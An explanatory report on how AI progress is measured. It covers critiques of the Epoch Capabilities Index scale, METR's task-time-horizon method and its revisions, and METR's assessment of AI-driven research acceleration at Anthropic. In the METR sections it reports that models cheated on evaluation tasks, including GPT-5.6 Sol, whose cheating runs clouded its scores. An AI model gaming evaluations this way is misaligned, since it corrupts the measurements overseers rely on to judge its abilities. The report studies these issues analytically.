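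The intervals on the ECI come from an assumption that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve, with only its position and steepness varying between benchmarks. One could replace each ability a with g(a), where g is any strictly increasing function, and adjust every benchmark's curve to match without changing any predicted score or the order of the models. But an exponential g would turn steady progress into exponential progress, and a g that shrinks every interval above the April 2024 level to 8/15 of its size would remove the acceleration. Both versions fit the benchmark scores equally well, so the choice between them depends on which curves seem more natural.

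Lewis accepts that swapping one ordinary curve for another would make little difference to the overall picture. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. The harder problem is the assumption that all benchmarks have the same curve shape. Lewis sees no good reason why scores on very different kinds of test should all relate to general capability in the same way.

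The sizes of the jumps between well-known models give some reason for doubt. When Ho and colleagues included older data, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that jump less noticeable, or that data on the older models are too sparse. Lewis argues that the intervals depend on the statistical model's assumptions and needn't match anyone's sense of progress. People's impressions are also unreliable, so this example is weak evidence either way.

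More specifically, he also suggests that the acceleration may reflect a change in the skills the index measures. Benchmark developers choose tasks that distinguish between current models, and from 2024 they produced many new tests of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models did well. The index may therefore have shifted somewhat towards these skills just as models were improving at them, which would make progress look faster.

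As evidence, Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones (about twice as steep without the penalty on large values). This suggests that the measuring instrument changed, but a steeper slope doesn't by itself exaggerate progress. In the example with models A, B and C, the steeper slope made C's lead smaller. Lewis acknowledges that the index may have handled the change correctly. He adds that most of the data come from recent models, so the slopes of much easier or harder benchmarks could look shallow just because scores on them are close to the maximum or minimum.

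### Replies to the argument

Some readers of *General capability* replied that different measures of AI agree too well for the scale to be arbitrary. Ho and colleagues found that ability on their scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long people need to do them. This is good evidence that the index captures something general, but poor evidence that its intervals are equal, because even a very distorted scale can produce a high correlation. Lewis notes that the ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order, even though ranks contain no information about the size of the gaps between models.

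METR's data also seem to confirm the acceleration, but Lewis suspects that the same flaw produces it in both measures. METR's task set combines a group of very short tasks with a group of longer ones, and progress speeds up roughly where models move from one group to the other. If Lewis is right, METR's data shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Another commenter suggested taking the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns the curve into straight lines. Lewis replied that this is convenient for drawing a graph but doesn't show whether capability grows in proportion to the horizon or to its logarithm. The same data would mean explosive progress in the first case and steady progress in the second.

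Changing the benchmarks is a more practical way to test the index. Ho and colleagues removed random groups of benchmarks 100 times, and the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, close to the original 0.55. In 95% of the runs it was between 0.43 and 0.64. They also compared benchmarks for which AI companies had reported results with the rest. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the first set, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the average rate of progress doesn't seem to depend on a few odd benchmarks or on companies preparing for particular tests. But neither check tests for a change in the kind of benchmark around 2024, because random removal leaves the mix of old and new benchmarks roughly as it was.

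Tests on narrower sets of tasks address that question more directly, with mixed results. Epoch found the acceleration in a group of maths benchmarks but not on WeirdML, a single benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Lewis thinks this fits his explanation, since WeirdML stays the same throughout, while most of the maths benchmarks are recent. But one benchmark is weak evidence, and progress may really have sped up in some fields and not in others. An obvious next step would be to refit the index with only the older or only the newer benchmarks, but Lewis did not try this because he expected the smaller data set to be so noisy that even a real acceleration might not show up.

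*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* doubts that adding more benchmarks would cancel out the distortions. This doubt seems right if new tests keep following what models have recently learned to do, because the errors would then all be in the same direction.

Other commenters asked whether the exact shape of the curve matters if practically every measure is improving, and for many purposes it doesn't. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, used the ECI to measure how far behind the frontier the models in those papers were. Its two main results had the same direction with the Artificial Analysis index, although only 55% of the papers could be scored that way.

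This objection does not apply to lags in time either. If one company reaches a score eight months after another, the lag is eight months however the scale is stretched, because both companies reached the same score. The same is true of the lag of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The objection does apply to the 90% acceleration, because that figure compares progress on the lower part of the scale before April 2024 with progress on the upper part since.

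## The length of tasks that models can complete

METR's time horizon measures models in human working time, a more familiar unit than ECI points. A model's 50% horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

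METR's chart became very popular. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The chart has also drawn a lot of criticism, much of which METR agrees with.

### From human times to a horizon

METR needed tasks that were easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for the models of 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no benchmark covered that range, so METR combined three. The shortest tasks are 66 single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. The longest include those from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cyber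 security tasks, covers most of the range in between. Nearly all the tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check.

METR then measures how long the tasks take people. It pays skilled contractors to do them as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. The contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8), while the ordinary average is five.

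To test a model, METR first uses a small practice set of tasks to choose a harness. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set, up to a limit on tokens and time. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and METR rescores these where necessary. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

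Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task, the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The parameter b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

On METR's original task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two numbers determine the whole curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so b × log₂(289/27) must equal the natural logarithm of 4. That is b × 3.42 = 1.39, so b is about 0.41. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third.

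| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The curve is quite shallow. A 16-hour task is more than three times as long as the model's 50% horizon, but the predicted success rate is 33%. So a model can complete some tasks far beyond its horizon. In early 2026, when the measured horizons of the best models were still well under a day, AI agents produced imperfect but working versions of a web browser and a C compiler. These jobs would have taken people weeks or months, though they were unusually well specified.

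The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work on its own. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model may finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours. Several short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share the work. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

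A 50% success rate can also combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, a second attempt at every task would raise the overall success rate from 50% to about 58%, compared with 75% if the model had an independent, even chance on every attempt.

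### The series from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview

In January 2026, METR released a second version of its suite, called Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with METR's confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Release | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
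|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 5 (3–10) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its task families, tasks and runs, and refitting the curve to each sample. The spread of the results shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite. Adding long tasks to the suite made the estimate for Opus 4.5 more precise, but the upper bound is still 2.3 times the central value.

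The new estimates are generally within the old intervals, but they are lower for early models and higher for recent ones, so the trend is steeper. METR publishes its doubling times in days.

| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the 1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17 times |

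The first row hardly changed because METR reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The other rows show how much the rate depends on the starting date and the tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it calls a natural consequence of updating the suite without rigid selection rules. It considers the new suite better overall, but since a partial update changed the rate this much, the 89-day figure shouldn't be treated as precise.

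METR also changed its testing software, which had a smaller effect. On the original tasks, the change lowered o3's time horizon from 94 to 78 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. Two of the five models METR compared, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software. On the new suite, METR compared three models and found very small differences.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the parameters of a fitted curve from becoming extreme. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The January figures in the table don't include it. At a doubling time of 89 days, even the full 20% equals only about a month of progress. But the change reflects a bigger problem. When a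 model passes most of the tasks, there are few data near the point where its curve crosses 50%, so small changes in the analysis move that point a long way.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. That month, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for this estimate and reports that David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the original paper, called the measurement "extremely noisy". If horizons double every four months, the interval covers more than a year of progress.

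METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May but reported only that the model's horizon was "at least 16 hours", warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite. The 80% horizon is more useful here because it lies well within the range of the tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at about four hours for Mythos Preview.

Cheating made the next result even harder to interpret. In June 2026, METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated, and it did not consider the figures robust. In principle, a tester can count such a run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. The choice would make little difference for a model near the middle of the suite, but when a model passes almost everything, a few disputed runs on the longest tasks can determine where the curve crosses 50%.

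The series also has gaps. By August 2026, METR had not published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR says it lacks the capacity to cover every release, and it warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

### Whether human time measures difficulty

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the time a task takes people is a poor proxy for its difficulty. Supporting examples are easy to find. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand takes a person many minutes and a computer almost no time. Conversely, people can usually solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles within minutes, but the best models still failed almost all of them in May 2025, when o3 already had a horizon of about two hours on METR's tasks.

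METR's main evidence for measuring tasks by how long they take people is that, on its own tasks, human time was "strongly predictive" of whether models succeeded, according to its summary of the 2025 paper. The models of the time completed almost all the tasks that took people under four minutes and fewer than 10% of those that took more than about four hours. This is good support for using the measure within software work, but it doesn't apply to all other work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Any mention of "a two-hour horizon" should therefore specify the kind of task, and a horizon for AISI's cyber tasks is a different quantity from METR's.

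Even within METR's suite, difficulty for AI models does not rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Fithian instead used item-response theory, which estimates difficulty from patterns of success and failure, and fitted a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and nearly a straight line elsewhere. A 20-minute task is therefore hardly more difficult for AI models than a 3-minute one, and moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian's estimates were also better at predicting results left out of the fit.

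The flat stretch affects the doubling times because models went through it in 2024 and early 2025. From GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon rose from 5 to 60 minutes in about nine and a half months, doubling every 80 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, it rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, doubling every 113 days. Three models with wide intervals can't establish a slowdown. But the comparison suggests that some of the very fast growth since 2024 came from tasks that took people longer without being much harder for models, which supports Lewis's suspicion that the mix of tasks in METR's suite exaggerates the acceleration. The mix probably doesn't explain all of the acceleration, since 113 days is still much shorter than the full series' doubling time of 196 days.

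Marcus also criticises the 50% bar. Few employers would want a worker who fails half the time, and for many uses even 80% is too low. The horizon depends heavily on the bar. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was less than a tenth of its 50% horizon, and extending the same fitted curve to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds.

That last figure deserves little trust, for the same reasons METR gives for not publishing a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. A few broken tasks could also ruin the estimate. The 50% horizon is the easiest to estimate, and METR expects trends at higher success rates to be similar because those at 50% and 80% are very similar. This is a reasonable defence of using the 50% horizon to measure change, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which jobs they can hand over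 without checking.

How reliable a model needs to be depends on how hard it is to check its work. A model that succeeds half the time may save a lot of work if a program can test the result in seconds, but it may save none if a person has to read every line to find the mistake. METR's tasks are all of the first kind, because their success criteria allow automatic scoring.

### The people who set the times

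In his article for Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that METR relied on too few human testers and that they weren't representative. Every horizon depends on how long these testers took to complete the tasks, so the horizons are too long if the testers were slow and too short if they were unusually quick.

METR acknowledges that its times are probably longer than professionals would need in their own jobs, because the contractors see each task for the first time, whereas professionals know their own code and their colleagues' habits. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, not what someone who already knows the project could do.

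METR's human times can also be too short, because they include only successful attempts. If three people try a hard task and only the fastest finishes, the recorded time is that person's. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. It also included the uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exactly known, and this widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would have a larger effect, moving the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.5, that means anything from about 2 hours 20 minutes to over 12 hours.

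The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, and there is a simple reason to expect this. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is also twice as long, and the ratio between an early and a late model stays the same. On a logarithmic chart the whole line moves up without becoming any steeper. A factor of 2.3 then amounts to 1.2 doublings, so at a doubling time of four months it would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months. (AI wrote practically all the code for this analysis, but the author has published it for others to check.)

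This argument fails if the error changes with the length of the task. For example, ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have used stronger testers on the harder tasks, which the public data can't rule out. Their times would then be shorter than a typical tester's, so the horizons of recent models would be too low compared with those of early ones, and the true growth would be faster than METR estimates.

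The lack of measured times for long tasks has the same kind of effect, but it could make the doubling time look either too short or too long. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. If errors in these estimates doubled Opus 4.5's horizon and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the corrected doubling time between the two would be 193 days instead of 113. If the errors halved Opus 4.5's horizon, it would be 80 days. So the reassuring result about doubling times holds for errors that affect all tasks alike, and is least secure for the recent part of the trend, which most forecasts use.

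METR agrees that it has too few long tasks and has made adding them a priority, but measuring how long people take to complete such tasks requires many hours of work. Timing three people on each of thirty 40-hour tasks would take 3,600 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person.

### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

Witkin's other main criticism is that the tasks are unrealistic. Real work often has vague goals, depends on other people, and lacks a program that checks the result. METR itself describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and reports that models did worse on the messier tasks in its original study. In later work, it found that scores drop substantially when it judges the whole result instead of relying only on automatic tests. It also says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. Second Thoughts similarly argues that many readers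 took the original paper as confirmation that AI would replace most remote workers within five years, although the study provides little evidence on that question.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the trend implies for messy work. If messiness only lowers the time horizon by a constant factor, models are improving at messy work as quickly as the trend suggests, but with a delay. At a doubling time of four months, even a tenfold gap is a delay of only about 13 months. If progress on messy work is slower, the gap grows and the trend overstates that progress.

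Naam argues that the gap between horizons on benchmarks and on real tasks is large and growing. From figures that Google and OpenAI published about their own staff's use of AI, he estimates that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He acknowledges that part of the gap comes from how task length is measured, because an expert in the particular field may need only a tenth of the time that METR's testers took. Correcting for the full factor of ten would leave the benchmark horizons about three or four times as long.

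That remainder is much smaller than a factor of 33, though ten is the upper end of the range, so the real gap may be larger. Naam's stronger finding is that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend implies. Four months is a short period, but comparing growth rates is the right approach because a difference in units alone can't explain a difference in growth rates.

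### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published results that address several of these criticisms. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research and development. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

The update adds two kinds of task to the suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on coverage in MIT Technology Review. One kind would take people far longer than the tasks in the original suite. The other is more open-ended and includes work that calls for judgement. The longer suite solves saturation for now, but the human times for the longest tasks are estimates, so doubts remain about how long such tasks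 really take.

The exponential trend continued on longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and rounded, but they agree fairly well with the earlier series. A 40-hour week is 7.5 times the 320 minutes of Opus 4.5, which came out a little over nine months before Astra. That implies a doubling about every 3.2 months, although the two results come from different test suites.

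The new doubling time is about 110 days (3.6 months), which is slower than the 89 days from January but much faster than the original seven months. Faisal and Newsroom America both write that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, which is close to more recent estimates, but the 2025 paper gave seven months. Their figure makes it look as if the pace has barely changed, although it has nearly doubled since the original paper.

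The ECI provides a rough check. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points go with one doubling of the 80% horizon. The index has risen by 14 to 15 points a year, so the horizon should double nearly three times a year, or a little over every four months. The rule comes from models in METR's own earlier sample, so this isn't independent evidence, but it would have been worrying if the two had come apart on the new tasks. (METR's separate study of Anthropic relied on the company's version of the ECI to measure acceleration, as described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.)

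Models did considerably worse on the tasks that call for judgement. One task was to design new evaluations of AI models, which METR's researchers then scored. A year earlier, models' designs were "clearly below the bar", but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar". Another task was to score philosophical arguments, and models did worse than people at it.

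Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and Faisal's article says that no model cleared the bar. Both are hard to reconcile with METR's own rating of borderline above the bar. The rating is probably the better guide, since the other two accounts are journalists' paraphrases. If it is right, the models improved a lot in a year and ended up close to the minimum that a researcher would accept.

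The difference between the two kinds of task probably comes from how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best where a program can check success automatically, as in coding and maths. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. METR's original suite also required tasks that could be checked automatically, so it mostly measured progress on the kind of work that is easiest to train for. The trend may therefore overstate how fast models are improving at other work.

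Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. These tasks are much harder to turn into a trend because they have no common scale like the time a human would take, and experts have to score each result. Small samples and changing standards can easily hide a year's progress or create the appearance of it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

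## Evidence from inside the AI companies

Tests of finished models show how fast the models improve, but not why. One possible reason is that AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If this speeds up research, better models arrive sooner and speed up research further, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. It is impossible to separate this effect from that of bigger training runs or more staff using public scores, so most of the useful evidence is inside the companies.

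METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and on 5 November published the most detailed look so far at evidence from inside an AI company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### What METR could see

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the data, which includes benchmark scores for internal models, the computing power used for training, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents, and records of how much more efficient Anthropic's training methods had become. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too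 sensitive.

METR worked from scores that Anthropic supplied, along with sample tasks. It did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

METR accepted free tokens but no payment. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. A bigger concern is that METR depends on companies' goodwill for future access, and it acknowledges that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect that access. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had a commercial interest in how investors read the findings.

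### A bend in October 2025

METR's main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). In one year, the company made about as much progress on benchmarks as in the previous two.

METR's overall estimate, which also draws on evidence it could not publish, is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The team had some internal disagreements, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, so "about twice" is the view of most of the project's staff.

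The 1.9 figure depends on how METR does the analysis. Other reasonable choices give results from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the confidence interval. Luisa Rodriguez, who presented the findings on the 80,000 Hours podcast, says almost every version came out at around two, so the 1.1 is probably an outlier.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR says the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Rodriguez describes the first possibility as Anthropic catching up. In that case, the company really did speed up, but it might slow again once it had closed the gap.

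The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, by a different method. Anthropic trained Claude Mythos in a much larger run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. In the year after October 2025, Anthropic made as much progress as would have taken 1.9 years at the old pace. Ord attributes roughly half a year of this to the jump and the remaining 1.4 years to a faster underlying pace. This seems a fair objection to the benchmark estimate, though it still leaves a substantial acceleration. However, Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced by it.

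### Models that only Anthropic has

Three unreleased models strongly affect the estimate. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and The Indian Express reports that their training finished in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. Rodriguez says all three are better than any model the public has seen.

Anthropic's estimate in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer internal models. If Mythos had been a single step up, later models should have returned to the old slope, but the internal ones haven't. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single step and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

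A growing delay between training and release can completely hide an acceleration. Suppose a company's models improve by 15 index points a year and the company releases each one two months after finishing it. The pace then doubles to 30 points a year, but over the next twelve months the delay grows from two months to seven. At the end of that year, the best internal model is 30 points better than at the start. The best public model is only 15 points better, the same yearly gain as before, because it reflects two months of progress at the old pace (2.5 points) and five months at the new one (12.5 points).

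These numbers are invented, but companies did hold models back in 2026, partly for safety reasons. The public index also follows the best model from any company, not just Anthropic's. Its steady rise of 14 to 15 points a year since 2024 would be compatible with a doubling at Anthropic if Anthropic started from behind or had not yet released its strongest models.

### Why METR credits AI with most of the speed-up

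More computing power, the obvious alternative explanation, does not seem to account for the upward bend in the trend. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but it did so before October 2025 too, and steady growth in compute should bring steady progress. Compute would have to grow faster than before to bend the trend upward. METR saw figures for training compute in many areas of the company's work and is confident that growth did not speed up.

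This doesn't fully answer Ord. Even if compute grows at an unchanged average rate, the amount used to train each model can rise in jumps, so progress will look unusually fast in a year with one very large training run. Data on more internal models over a longer period would settle the question.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI adds 0.8, and the pace would be 1.2 without it. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

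The public part of the argument works mostly by ruling out other explanations. Rodriguez says a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. The timing also supports the argument, though less than it seems to. The acceleration began in late 2025, about when Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours, but METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in that period.

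In interviews, staff described AI mainly as an assistant that makes people faster. One researcher told METR that Anthropic was finding promising directions "because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers reported "signs of life".

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

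METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's table of redactions lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the report's findings depended on the redacted information.

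Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, though keeping such a roadmap from competitors also serves Anthropic's commercial interests.

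Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks is ideal. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part that Anthropic left in. If so, the conclusion could hold even if the scores have weaknesses, but outsiders can't test it. Trusting METR's judgement is harder because METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

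According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This counts in its favour, because people who change their minds after seeing the data are somewhat more credible than people who find what they were looking for. However, halfway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

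### The companies' own measures

Other evidence on AI's contribution varies enormously, largely because each measure answers a different question.

| Evidence | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research index | Share of AI research work that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Anthropic's system cards | Growth in benchmark scores, compared with the earlier trend | At least 1.5 times (Opus 5.5), 1.7 times (Haiku 5.5) |
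| Anthropic's code records | Code merged per contributor per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Polls of Anthropic staff | Own productivity with AI, compared with none | About 12 times in October 2026 |
| METR's survey | Value of own work with AI, compared with none | 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 |
| METR's 2025 trial | Time that developers took on randomly assigned tasks | 19% longer with AI |

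Anthropic's index is useful for tracking how much responsibility its staff hand over to Claude, but it doesn't measure speed. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). The real effect could be larger because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller because people supervise the work it leads. Anthropic's own models also rated the work, so a change in how they rate it could look like a change in the work itself.

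*Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports on an August 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers, who said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their work to Claude, mostly the tedious parts. Six months later the index stood at under 1%. The gap largely reflects different definitions rather than a decline in Claude's usefulness, since delegating a tedious task is much easier than letting a model lead a piece of research.

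In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks and complete ones that take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI's claim is about ability, and a company with such an intern could still barely speed up its research if checking the intern's work took nearly as long as doing it. OpenAI hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

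The eightfold rise in merged code seems closer to a measure of output, but it doesn't necessarily mean that researchers produce eight times as many results. Thomas Kwa, writing for himself and not for METR, asked what it implies for a researcher's total effective output. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every result needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could do only twice as much other work, so the amount of code could only double. An eightfold rise means either that coding once took at least seven eighths of the time or that people now write much more code for each result.

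A less strict assumption is that the two kinds of work can partly replace each other, with research output equal to the square root of their product. Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work would then multiply output by √8, or about 2.8, if the new code is as useful as the old. Some of it probably isn't, since people write less valuable code when coding takes less effort. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

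Anthropic also reports in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that AI has sped up research least at the stage of choosing which goals to pursue. Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remained in its judgement about goals.

### Self-reports and controlled trials

Anthropic's staff gave the highest estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of the strongest internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

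Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals could go with a doubling for the company. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of the original time, which is a speed-up of 1.85 times.

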